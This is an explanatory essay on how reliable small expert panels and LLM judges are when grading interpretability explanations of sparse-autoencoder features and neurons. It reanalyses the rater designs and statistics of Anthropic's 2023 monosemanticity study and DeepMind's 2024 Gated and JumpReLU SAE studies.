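# How reliable are small expert panels that grade interpretability explanations

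## How a panel's score is built and where it can go wrong

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of what the field produces is short descriptions of what individual small parts of a network respond to. A large network has far too many parts for anyone to check every description carefully, and a wrong description can sound as plausible as a correct one. Researchers therefore ask a few colleagues, a few outside experts, or a language model (an "LLM judge") to grade a sample. Each grader, human or model, is called a rater. The statistics of small panels come mostly from educational testing. *Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017) traces that field's concern about chance in grading to Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1890 about the "element of chance" in competitive examinations.

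### Features, sparse autoencoders and explanations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by long lists of numbers called activations. Some of these numbers are the outputs of single neurons, and a single neuron often seems to stand for more than one thing. Anthropic's researchers described one such neuron on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's site for interpretability work. The neuron, in a small language model, responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One suspected cause is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons and give each concept its own combination of neurons.

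A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to undo the mixing. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, give the standard recipe. The SAE takes a list of activations x and converts it into a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero. It then rebuilds the original as a weighted sum,

x ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b,

where each v is a fixed direction, each f is the strength of that direction on the token at hand, and b is a constant. Training penalizes the SAE for rebuilding x badly and also for using many nonzero strengths, so it learns to describe each token with a few active directions out of many thousands. Each such direction is a feature. More generally, a feature is any direction or unit inside a network that is active on some inputs and not on others. Single neurons qualify too, which matters because some researchers have gone back to them: Tigges,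 Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that most neurons in a recent model have one role, or one role that dominates the rest.

An explanation is a short text saying what a feature responds to or does. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, lists two for feature 15,767 of an SAE for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-4o mini wrote "mentions of tornadoes and related terms". The older GPT-3.5 Turbo also named tornadoes but added the proper nouns Sikh, EF and Subaru. EF, at least, belongs, since meteorologists rate tornadoes on the EF scale. Two sensible graders could rank these explanations in opposite orders, because the short one is cleaner but the long one is more complete if the feature really does respond to "Subaru".

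### What a grader sees

Most explanations start from the same evidence that graders later use. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers run a large body of text through the network, collect the passages that activate a feature, and have a language model summarize them. A human grader typically works from a dashboard. Neuronpedia's guide *SAE Features* lists its parts: the passages that activate the feature most, the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely to come next, any existing explanations, and a box for testing the feature on new text. For the tornado feature, the promoted tokens include "adoes" and "tornado", but also fragments such as "avorite" and "aceae". The grader has to decide whether those last fragments count against the explanation.

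A description of the inputs that activate a neuron can also miss the neuron's effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that adds the token "John" on questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and on questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. A grader who looks only at activating passages could give that description full marks, while one who looks at the outputs might fail it.

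A rubric, the written rules for grading, is supposed to settle such matters in advance. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) gives its LLM judge fairly strict instructions. The judge receives passages with the most strongly activating words marked, and must treat those words as the primary evidence. It should reject a feature whose marked words have unrelated meanings, give no credit for describing only the topic of the whole sentence, and be conservative about vague wording such as "things" or "important words". The judge must still decide whether "related terms" is too vague for a tornado feature.

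### Three uses of a grade

Researchers use grades to support three different claims: that an explanation is good, that method A writes better explanations than method B, and that a given share of a network's features is interpretable. Testing specialists use "object of measurement" for whatever the grades are meant to tell apart, and "facet" for any condition of grading that could have been different. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), the object is the person who wrote the essays, and the facets are the writing tasks and the raters, which are samples of those that could have been used. The same grades can have different objects depending on the claim. The object is the explanation when the claim is about one explanation, but it is the method when the claim compares methods, and the particular features sampled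 then become another source of chance variation.

Luck in which features are sampled can have a large effect. He and colleagues compared their own explainer with GPT-5 on 300 features from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In one test, a judge model read an explanation and picked which of three sets of text the network wrote while the experimenters amplified the feature. Their explainer scored 76 percent and GPT-5 scored 70. When they redrew the sample of features 10,000 times, the 95 percent interval for the six-point lead ran from 0 to 12 points, so the lead was hard to tell from no lead. The test used a single automated judge, so this uncertainty doesn't include any disagreement between raters.

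The share of features or neurons reported as interpretable depends on both the sample and the cut-off for calling one interpretable. Paulo and Belrose asked people to pick, from five passages, the one that did not activate a feature. Of 56 features, one in seven scored below 30 percent. If those 56 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 7 to 26 percent. The cut-off can matter even more. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and measure all changed between the two results, and Cammarata notes that the new figure depends on the threshold for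 weak activations and on what counts as "one thing".

A panel's score also depends on how much weight each feature gets. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the most dominant features, a small group that accounts for a disproportionate share of the activation, are systematically less interpretable than the rest. An average that counts every feature equally hides this difference.

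### Splitting a score into parts

The simplest model of a grade is a sum:

score = overall mean + feature effect + rater effect + leftover.

The feature effect is how far the panel's average score for a feature's explanation is above or below its average for all explanations. The rater effect is how far a rater's average score is above or below that of the average rater. Margaret Wu (2017) gives an equivalent formula for essay scores, with a true score, a rater severity and a random error.

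In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Chloe each grade three explanations from 1 to 10. The first explains the tornado feature. The second explains a feature that responds to watermelons, which *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) uses as an illustration. The third explains a feature from He and colleagues that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

| Feature | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Mean |
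|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 10 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Watermelon | 7 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| "Hates" | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Mean | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6 |

The overall mean is 6. Subtracting it from the row means gives feature effects of +2, 0 and −2, and from the column means, rater effects of +1 for Ana, +1 for Ben and −2 for Chloe. The last number in each cell below is the leftover, the part of the score that the overall mean and these effects don't account for.

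| Feature | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 6 + 2 + 1 + 1 | 6 + 2 + 1 − 1 | 6 + 2 − 2 + 0 |
| Watermelon | 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 | 6 + 0 + 1 + 1 | 6 + 0 − 2 − 1 |
| "Hates" | 6 − 2 + 1 − 1 | 6 − 2 + 1 + 0 | 6 − 2 − 2 + 1 |

Squaring each part and adding over the nine cells gives a total variation of 48. Features account for 24 of this, raters for 18 and the leftover for 6, so half of the variation in these grades does not come from differences between the features.

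The leftover mixes a rater's stable opinion of an explanation with error. Ben's extra point for watermelon could be an opinion he would still hold tomorrow or a slip he would not repeat. We can't tell which if each rater grades each explanation only once. Bigger designs have the same limit. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) splits scores into 31 effects, and the most complex interaction is still mixed with error. Having raters grade some explanations twice would help separate the two.

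Chloe's strictness doesn't affect a ranking of the three features, because she takes the same amount off each, but it greatly distorts the share of features counted as interpretable. If a feature counts as interpretable when its explanation earns at least 5, Ben would report that all three features are interpretable, Ana two, and Chloe one.

Generalizability theory builds on this kind of split. It estimates how much of the spread comes from features, from raters and from what is left over, and calls these amounts variance components. It treats the panel's raters as a sample of those who might have served. It then computes the reliability of the panel's average on a scale from 0 to 1, and a follow-up calculation, the D study, predicts the reliability of panels of other sizes.

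### Who grades what

Ana, Ben and Chloe all graded every item, which makes their design crossed. In a nested design, each item goes to only one rater or subgroup. That saves work, which matters when there are hundreds of features to grade. But if the three had divided the items, with Chloe grading tornado, Ben watermelon and Ana "Hates", the grades would have been 6, 8 and 4. Watermelon would have ranked first, although the full panel puts it two points behind tornado.

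Nesting is most harmful when the raters are divided along the same lines as the groups being compared. If Ana grades every explanation from method A and Chloe grades every explanation from method B, method A starts with a lead of about three points, and it's impossible to tell from the grades alone whether that lead comes from the raters or from a better method.

In many real designs, raters grade only some of the same items. Wu analyzed a university entrance examination in which 20 raters graded 886 essays, with two raters per essay. The strictest and most lenient raters differed by more than one point on a scale from 0 to 8. This figure may not carry over to people grading explanations, but it came from a high-stakes examination. Many-facet Rasch analysis suits partly overlapping data because it places items, raters and rubric criteria on one log-odds scale and estimates each rater's severity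 on that scale. Raters need not have graded the same set of items, as long as enough shared items link them.

### How raters go wrong

Severity is a rater's steady tendency to grade lower than other raters do. Eckes calls severity and its opposite, leniency, the most pervasive and detrimental rater effects. A severe grader might take two points off the explanation "mentions of tornadoes and related terms" for leaving out Subaru, and grade every other explanation just as strictly. In the additive model, severity is the rater effect, and it is the easiest problem to see and correct.

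Halo occurs when a grader's overall impression of an explanation influences grades that should be separate. Suppose a rubric asks for one grade on how well an explanation fits the activating passages and another on how well it predicts the feature's effect on the output. A grader who likes the tornado explanation because it fits the passages might also give it full marks for output effects, without looking at "avorite" and "aceae". The table above can't reveal halo because it has only one grade per explanation. When there are several criteria, halo makes the grades seem to confirm one another even though they reflect a single opinion.

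Central tendency is a grader's habit of scoring near the middle of the scale. A paper by He and colleagues shows two explanations of one feature in the model Gemma-2-9B, a vague one about web development and a specific one about the programming language Dart. A sentence written to fit the vague explanation did not activate the feature at all, while one written to fit the Dart explanation activated it strongly. If a cautious grader gives both explanations 3 out of 5, the scores don't record that difference, and subtracting the grader's mean will not recover it.

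Drift is a change in a rater's standard over time. After reading two hundred vague explanations, a grader may accept one that she would have marked down earlier. If every rater works through the list in the same order and tires in the same way, the drift is counted as part of the feature effects, and features at the end of the list look better than they are. Shuffling the order separately for each rater turns this bias into ordinary noise.

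Graders can also be harsh on only one kind of item. For example, a grader who does not read code may mark down every explanation of a programming feature, and that harshness is counted in the leftover variation in scores.

### Reliability and validity

A panel's grades are reliable if another panel would give the same ones, and valid if they correctly reflect whether the explanation is true of the network. The discussion so far concerns only reliability, which is easy to misread because it depends on how much the graded items really differ. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), which deals with ratings of language models' behavior, reports a reliability of only 0.60 for one dimension and attributes it to nearly all the models scoring close to the ceiling rather than to unusual disagreement among raters. A panel that grades only easy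 features will have the same problem.

High reliability does not guarantee that a panel is right. For example, GPT-5 explained the "Hates" feature as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". "Hates" is such a verb, so a panel that read only the activating passages could well agree that the explanation fits. But a sentence full of these verbs ("checks", "signs", "sends") produced an activation of 0, while a sentence listing film titles with "Hates" in them produced 12.44, higher than anything in Neuronpedia's records for that feature. This test used only one sentence of each kind, but it is still better evidence than agreement among people who have all read the same passages.

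A more general problem with activating passages is that they show only where a feature is active, not where it fails to activate. Tian and colleagues had a language model write new passages resembling those that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature responded. Of 1,347 features with high automated interpretability scores, 82 responded to no more than half of the new passages. Human annotators who did not know which passages were which rated 79 percent of the passages that failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its activating texts, compared with 83 percent of the passages that did activate it. This suggests that the failures were not due to flaws in the new passages.

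Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random parameters, had a language model explain the features, and scored the explanations automatically. In many settings the scores were similar to those for trained models, although the gap was wider for small models. The explanations could still have been correct, because features of the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, which is easy to describe correctly. Good explanations for most features therefore don't show that we understand what a network has learned, and adding raters would not change that.

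Wu points out that the rater who differs most from the others may be the best one, so screening raters by their agreement with the rest could remove the best rater. On a panel grading the "-s" explanation, for example, that rater might be the only person who typed a sentence into the test box.

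## One rater and a 14-point rubric: Anthropic's 2023 study

Anthropic used a single rater in an early study of SAEs, *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and compared the SAEs' features with the neurons. They mostly analyzed one SAE with 4,096 features. Their results describe the typical feature in that SAE after they set aside 168 features that never activated and 292 that activated on fewer than one token in a million. They regarded the rarely active features as an artifact of training and found almost none of them interpretable.

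At the time, the researchers trusted no metric more than human judgment. The only rater was Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, who had written the rubric with a colleague, Nick Turner. Jermyn graded a random set of features and neurons without knowing which were which.

Earlier work had mostly graded neurons on the passages that activate them most. Many neurons seem to have one meaning at high activations but have several at lower ones. Even a good feature is less precise when it is weakly active. For one feature in the study that responds to Arabic script, 98 percent of the tokens are Arabic when it is strongly active, but only 25 percent are when it is barely active. The researchers therefore divided the range from zero to the highest activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12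 out of 14 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons.

### The rubric

| Step | What the rater does | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forms an interpretation from the activating passages in all intervals and the tokens that the feature promotes | none |
| 2 | Rates confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| 3 | Rates how well the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| 4 | Rates how well the promoted tokens fit it | 0–3 |
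| 5 | If some promoted tokens don't fit, checks whether a gap in effect size separates them from those that do | 0–1 |
| 6 | Rates how specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The rubric's points add up to 15, but the highest possible score is 14. A rater who gives full marks in step 4 has found no promoted tokens that don't fit the explanation, so step 5 doesn't apply and adds 0 points.

A feature that promotes stray tokens can still score 14, the same as one that promotes none. For the tornado feature, a rater might take off one point in step 4 for fragments such as "avorite" and give it back in step 5 because "tornado" has a much larger effect.

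### How the rubric invites halo

Every grade after step 1 depends on the interpretation from step 1. A rater who can't think of one has nothing to be confident in or to compare the tokens with, so this single failure produces all five zeros behind a score of 0. Bricken and colleagues read the median neuron's score of 0 as a sign that the annotator could not form any hypothesis.

A low score may sometimes mean that the rater missed the pattern. The researchers mention features that made no sense to them at first but did after a closer look. The "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap describe would be hard to grade with this rubric. A rater who notices that the password-cracking and Gospel passages both lead up to the name "John" could give it high marks throughout, while another who sees only software and scripture might give it 0.

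High scores are partly circular, because the rater bases the interpretation on the activating and promoted tokens and then grades how well those same tokens fit it. Some degree of fit is therefore guaranteed. Step 6 partly offsets this, since a vague interpretation such as "English words" would fit many features and lose points. But the same rater also judges how specific the interpretation is, after already scoring their confidence in it.

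Sub-scores can rise and fall together even without halo. Another feature in the study responds to DNA sequences and promotes the tokens that make them up, so it deserves high marks in both step 3 and step 4. With one rater, a researcher can't tell how much of the agreement between sub-scores is deserved. If two raters, Ana and Ben, graded the same features, the researcher could check whether Ana's grade for the activating tokens still predicts Ben's grade for the promoted tokens, since Ana's overall impression can't affect Ben's grades.

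### Why consistent sub-scores are weak evidence

Researchers often check a rubric with several items by computing Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency. For k items it is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

Alpha approaches 1 when the items rise and fall together, because the total then varies a lot compared with the individual items. People tend to read a high alpha as a sign that the total is reliable, which is safe only if the items have separate errors. Halo breaks this condition by introducing an error that the items share.

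Suppose a rubric has four items, and the grade on each item is the sum of the feature's true quality, the rater's mistaken overall impression of the feature, and an error specific to that item. True quality and the item-specific errors each have a variance of 1. The mistaken impression is the same for all four items, and its variance is 0 for a rater without the halo effect and 1 for a rater with it.

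Without halo, each item has a variance of 2, so the four variances sum to 8. The total score has a variance of 20, because true quality affects all four items and contributes 4² × 1 = 16, while the slips contribute 4. Halo adds 1 to the variance of each item and 16 to the variance of the total.

| | Sum of item variances | Variance of total | Alpha | Correlation with a second rater's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
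| No halo | 8 | 20 | 0.80 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| Halo | 12 | 36 | 0.89 | 16/36 = 0.44 |

The last column assumes a second rater who is equally prone to halo but forms mistaken impressions independently. Halo raises alpha from 0.80 to 0.89, while agreement between the raters falls by almost half. The numbers are invented, but halo would also raise alpha and lower agreement with other values. Adding a fifth or sixth item judged against the same interpretation would raise alpha further but add little information about the feature.

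### 412 intervals are not 412 observations

The 412 intervals came from 162 features and neurons, about two and a half from each. The rubric's confidence and specificity scores depend on the interpretation, which all intervals from one feature share. The score for promoted tokens also depends on the feature as a whole, because in a one-layer model the effect on the output scales with the activation. Only step 3, worth 5 of the 14 points, concerns the tokens in a particular interval. If Jermyn applied the rubric as written, two intervals from one feature received the same score out of 9 on the other steps, so their totals could differ by at most 5.

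Survey statisticians have a standard correction for grouped observations like these. With n observations in groups of average size m, and a correlation ρ between observations in the same group, the effective number of observations is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here n is 412 and m is 2.54. The effective number would be 412 if intervals of the same feature were unrelated, 233 if their correlation were 0.5, 184 if it were 0.8, and 162 if they were identical. The intervals share so many points that 0.8 seems closer to the truth than 0.5. At 0.8, a margin of error that ignored the grouping would be too narrow by a factor of about 1.5.

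Even 184 may be too high, because the formula treats different features as unrelated. The SAE contains several features for Arabic script and three for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. A rater who recognizes base64 in one of those features will recognize it in the others.

The intervals are still useful for a different question, how interpretability changes with activation strength. The researchers found that stronger intervals fit their interpretations better than weaker ones. This comparison benefits from having more than one interval per feature because it is between intervals of the same features.

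### What one rater could and could not establish

The main finding was the contrast between features and neurons, and one rater can support a contrast this large. If Jermyn graded harshly, that lowered both sets of scores and cancels out of the difference, just as Chloe's harshness did in the ranking of three features. It doesn't cancel perfectly at the ends of the scale, because a harsher rater could not have scored the median neuron below 0, but a 12-point gap on a 14-point scale leaves a lot of room for error. A second rater would erase the gap only by finding patterns in most of the neurons where Jermyn found none, or by finding none in most of the features.

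If the rater were harsher only on neurons, the comparison between neurons and features would be biased. Blinding is meant to prevent this, but the passages can reveal which kind of unit is being graded. A unit that responds to unrelated texts is probably a neuron, and a rater who expects neurons to be hard to interpret may give up on it sooner. Jermyn, the rater, also co-wrote the paper, whose argument depended on the features scoring well.

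Two automated tests in the same study reduce this worry, since neither used Jermyn's grades. In the first, Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote an explanation of each feature or neuron and then used it to predict activations on new text, with 540 predictions per feature. The predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. In the second, Claude used the explanations to judge whether a feature promotes a given token. It was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, where guessing would give 50. The tests support the finding that features score higher than neurons, but not the size of the difference. Claude still did somewhat better than chance on neurons, whereas the median neuron had scored 0 with Jermyn.

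Differences in raters' severity do not cancel out when scores are judged against an absolute standard. The researchers wrote that, "very subjectively", they found features quite interpretable if they scored above 8. A rater two points stricter than Jermyn would fail a feature that Jermyn had passed with a 10. Neither would be wrong by the rubric, because it doesn't define how much doubt separates a confidence of 2 from a confidence of 3.

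The rubric's arithmetic also makes 8 an odd cutoff, because an interval can count as quite interpretable even when none of its tokens fit the interpretation. If a feature has a clear, specific interpretation and well-matched promoted tokens, a rater could give a weak interval 3 for confidence, 3 for the promoted tokens and 3 for specificity. The total would be 9 even if step 3 added 0 because no tokens in the interval fit. Jermyn may well have lowered the confidence grade in such cases, but that would have been a personal decision, and another rater could have decided differently.

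With only one rater, the study could not estimate how much raters differ. If Jermyn was lenient by two points, the overall mean is two points too high, but the scores look the same as if Jermyn was average and the features were better. The usual formula for the variance between raters divides by the number of raters minus one, which is zero here. Having Jermyn grade everything again would have measured only Jermyn's own consistency. Scoring ten times as many features would have reduced the uncertainty from sampling features but not the uncertainty about the rater.

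### Two claims about neurons from 2026

In October 2026 Cammarata still cited the median neuron's score of 0 as an example of the older, pessimistic view of neurons. Cammarata then gave the estimate that 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and only about 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

These figures come from what Cammarata calls "preliminary audits". An automated tool did at least some of the judging and made mistakes. It reported unrelated functions for a neuron that responds to the Titanic, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. The tool had used only the text before each token. In sets that the researchers examined more closely, about 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, based on their strong activations. Cammarata describes these samples as relatively small. The essay's summary of the result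 doesn't give the number of neurons or judges.

The precision of the share depends on the missing count. If 45 of 50 randomly chosen poles had one main job, the 95 percent interval would run from about 78 to 97 percent. With 450 of 500, it would run from 87 to 92 percent. Neither interval would account for errors by the judge, which the Titanic case suggests can lower the share as well as raise it.

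In November 2026 Anthropic published a similar-sounding claim by Shone and Dunlap that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their summary, too, omits the number of cases and who or what decided that two concepts were unrelated. One such case in 100 would be compatible with a true rate from nearly zero to 5.4 percent, and 10 in 1,000 with a rate from 0.5 to 1.8 percent. If several cases came from the same neuron, the grouping problem from the 2023 study would apply here as well.

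Cammarata also measures something different from Shone and Dunlap, who look at a neuron on one occasion rather than a neuron pole across the contexts in which it activates. A neuron that added "John" in one passage and "Paris" in another would have two jobs, but it would not contribute two concepts at once. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that researchers use several criteria for saying that a unit has a single meaning, including that it fires on a coherent set of inputs, that a short description covers its behavior, and that it plays one causal role. A unit can meet one of these criteria and fail another. The 2023 rubric combined the first two with a check on outputs, which is one reason a median of 0 then and a share of 90 percent now don't measure a change in the same quantity.

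Another reason is that the 2023 study deliberately sampled weak activations, while Cammarata's closer checks concentrated on strong ones. A grader can reasonably give weak activations little weight if they hardly affect what a network does. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in one mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts on each token, the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9 percent.

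That result may not hold as well for other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in 23 open models and measured the share of neurons each had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share ranged from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, compared with 7.8 percent in the model Tigges and colleagues studied. A panel that graded only the strongest 8 percent of activations in a Gemma model would therefore leave out many that the model needs.

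## Panels of five and seven: Google DeepMind's 2024 studies

A year after Anthropic's study, researchers at Google DeepMind replaced the single rater with small panels. They had built new kinds of SAE and asked only whether the features were as interpretable as those in earlier SAEs, a narrower question than Anthropic's.

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) addresses a flaw in the standard sparse autoencoder (SAE). The training penalty that keeps most features at zero also reduces the strength of the features that should be active. A Gated SAE computes whether a feature is active separately from how active it is, and the penalty applies only to the first computation. In typical settings, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active features to rebuild a model's activations equally well. This improvement would be of little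 use if the features had become harder to understand.

### How the panels graded

The team compared Gated and baseline SAEs on the language models Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. They looked at three sites in each of several layers: the output of the attention step, which moves information between tokens; the output of the MLP step, which processes each token separately; and the residual stream, the running total that both steps add to.

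Five raters graded the Pythia features. At each of 15 combinations of site and layer, each rater took one random feature from the baseline SAE and one from the Gated SAE, for 150 features in total. Seven raters graded the Gemma features at 12 combinations. Six of them took one feature from each SAE and the seventh took two from each, for 192 in total. All the raters had co-written the paper or were colleagues with experience of interpreting SAE features. They looked for an explanation of each feature, wrote it down if they found one, and then judged whether the feature was interpretable by answering "Yes", "Maybe" or "No".

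The raters saw the features in random order, without knowing which SAE, site or layer each came from. However, a debugging problem meant that they graded Gemma's 64 attention features separately and knew the site of each. A rater who expected attention features to be obscure could have graded all 64 more harshly. That would have lowered the scores of both kinds of SAE, so knowing the site is a bigger problem for comparing sites than for comparing Gated with baseline SAEs.

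### The result in 171 pairs

Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted "No" as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2. They paired each baseline label with a Gated label from the same rater, model, site and layer, which gave 171 pairs. Their contingency table for each language model counts the pairs with each combination of labels, such as "Maybe" for the baseline feature and "Yes" for the Gated one.

The Gated label was 0.13 higher on average (90 percent interval 0 to 0.26), a net gain of about 22 steps over 171 pairs. The interval's width implies that the differences within pairs had a standard deviation of about 1.03 steps, much larger than the average difference. That would fit, for example, 76 ties, 65 pairs that differed by one step and 30 that differed by two.

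| Comparison | Pairs | 90% interval for Gated minus baseline | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 171 | 0 to 0.26 | 0.060 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 75 | −0.07 to 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-7B | 96 | −0.04 to 0.29 | 0.13 |
| MLP outputs | 57 | 0.18 to 0.63 | 0.003 |
| Attention outputs | 57 | −0.16 to 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Residual stream | 57 | −0.28 to 0.12 | 0.59 |

The overall average may hide a real difference between sites. Gated features scored 0.40 higher on MLP outputs but only 0.05 higher on attention outputs, and 0.07 lower in the residual stream. The p-value for the MLP result is 0.003, which would still be below 0.01 after multiplying by three to correct for testing three sites. But the team also ran tests for layers and raters, and running more tests makes it more likely that one of them gives such a low p-value by chance. A new panel could test whether the MLP advantage holds.

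### What pairing by rater removes

Statisticians call this arrangement blocking. Each rater is a block, and every comparison takes place within a block, so a rater's severity cancels out of the difference.

In the team's tests for rater effects, the Gemma raters' labels differed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), but their Gated-minus-baseline differences did not (p = 0.76). For Pythia the pattern was reversed (p = 0.13 for the labels and 0.05 for the differences), which is slight evidence that the five Pythia raters disagreed about which kind of SAE was better. Blocking does not remove that kind of disagreement, and the paper describes no adjustment for it in the interval. The interval is therefore best read as applying to these raters, and another panel might add more uncertainty.

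As in Anthropic's study, a rater's severity doesn't fully cancel out in a comparison of two methods if the rater is at either end of the scale. With only three possible answers, a rater who almost always says "Yes", or almost always says "No", produces mostly ties. Ties pull the average difference toward zero, so the methods look more alike than they are.

### One rater per feature

Every rater graded features from both kinds of SAE, but only one rater graded each feature. If a rater said "Yes" to a baseline feature and "No" to a Gated one, the Gated feature may be less interpretable, or the rater may have missed a pattern that another rater would have seen.

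The same contingency tables could come from two situations. The raters might agree about every feature, with the labels varying because some features are clear and others are not. Or all the features might be equally clear, with the labels varying because the raters are guessing. A second panel grading the same 342 features would reproduce the 0.13 in the first situation but could get quite a different number in the second. The study's data can't distinguish the two, so they can't be used to estimate how reliable a label is.

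Grading each feature once is still a good design for comparing methods. Grading another feature reduces both rater noise and the luck of which features are in the sample, while grading the same feature again reduces only rater noise. If feature differences and rater noise contribute equally to the variation in labels, grading half as many features twice would have taken the same number of ratings but made the interval about 22 percent wider. A compromise would be to have a second rater grade 40 of the 342 features, which would add 12 percent to the work and give at least a rough estimate of disagreement.

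### Why "no difference found" does not mean "equal"

A p-value of 0.06 means that the data did not quite rule out Gated SAEs being no better than the baseline. To show that two methods are practically equal, a researcher has to choose a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter, and check that the whole 90 percent interval lies inside it. The interval here runs from 0 to 0.26, so the margin would have to be larger than 0.26. That is equivalent to 13 in every 100 features moving from "No" to "Yes", a difference many researchers would care about.

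The evidence is better for the weaker claim that Gated features are not worse. The lower end of the overall interval is 0, and the lower ends for the separate models are only slightly below 0. The team needed this claim most, and their conclusion that Gated features are "at least comparable" fits the data well. The abstract's "similarly interpretable" is harder to justify, because the results are also consistent with a fairly large advantage for Gated features.

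The study was also too small to confirm an advantage of the size it estimated. If the true difference were 0.13 and the pairs varied as much as before, a repeat with 171 pairs would reach p < 0.05 only about half the time. Reaching it 80 percent of the time would require about 390 pairs.

### The JumpReLU study

The second DeepMind study, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), introduced the JumpReLU SAE, which learns a threshold for each feature and sets any activation below it to zero. The study used a newer model, Gemma 2 9B, to compare JumpReLU SAEs with Gated SAEs and with TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token.

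The study used 81 SAEs, covering three sites, three layers and three levels of sparsity for each of three architectures. Each of five raters graded one feature from every SAE, in random order, answering "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether it was mostly monosemantic (had a single meaning). This produced 405 labels, or 135 for each architecture, with each rater contributing 27 of those 135. As in the Gated study, every rater graded features from every architecture, but only one rater graded each feature.

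The architectures received similar shares of each answer. The team gave a separate 95 percent interval for each share, treating the labels as independent draws. The design would have allowed them to pair the labels by rater and SAE setting, as in the Gated study, but they did not.

Such a panel could miss a difference of 10 percentage points between two architectures. If 70 percent of features from each architecture deserve a "Yes" and the panel rates 135 from each, the 95 percent interval for the difference extends about 11 points either way. Even if the architectures were equal, the panel would have only about a 12 percent chance of showing that they differ by less than 10 points. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 360 features per architecture. A paired analysis might need somewhat fewer, but 135 would probably still be too few.

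An automated test in the same paper covered far more features, 1,000 from each of 154 SAEs. Google's Gemini Flash model explained the features and predicted their activations, as Claude had in Anthropic's study. Here Rajamanoharan and colleagues did find a "small but notable" improvement in the average from Gated to JumpReLU SAEs, though scores varied much more within each architecture. The test may measure something different from what the raters judged, partly because the model predicted activations on the same passages it had used to write the explanations. But a real difference too small to detect with 135 features would also produce this result.

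The panel was unlikely to see rare problems either. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have more features that activate on over 10 percent of tokens than Gated SAEs do. Each of these features affects far more text than a typical one, and the paper reports that they tend to be less interpretable. They make up less than 0.06 percent of the features in any of these SAEs, so a random sample of 135 would usually contain none.

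The automated test also included an untrained SAE with random parameters, which scored markedly worse. The human panel had no such control. Mixing in a few features from the untrained SAE without telling the raters would have shown whether they could recognize bad features. Without that check, similar ratings could mean either that the architectures are alike or that the raters' answers don't reflect the differences.

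### Two authors and one verdict

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used two raters, both authors, but kept no separate scores. The two "collectively inspected" 30 random features from each of 14 SAEs. They used fairly strict criteria, such as a clear pattern in all 20 of the passages that activated a feature most and in a sample of weaker activations.

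In GPT-2 Small, the share of interpretable features ranged from 60 percent in layer 8 to 97 percent in three other layers, with an average of 80 percent. The 95 percent interval is 40.6 to 77.3 percent for layer 8 and 82.8 to 99.9 percent for layer 4, one of the three layers at 97 percent. These intervals don't overlap, so the two layers probably differ, if both were held to the same standard.

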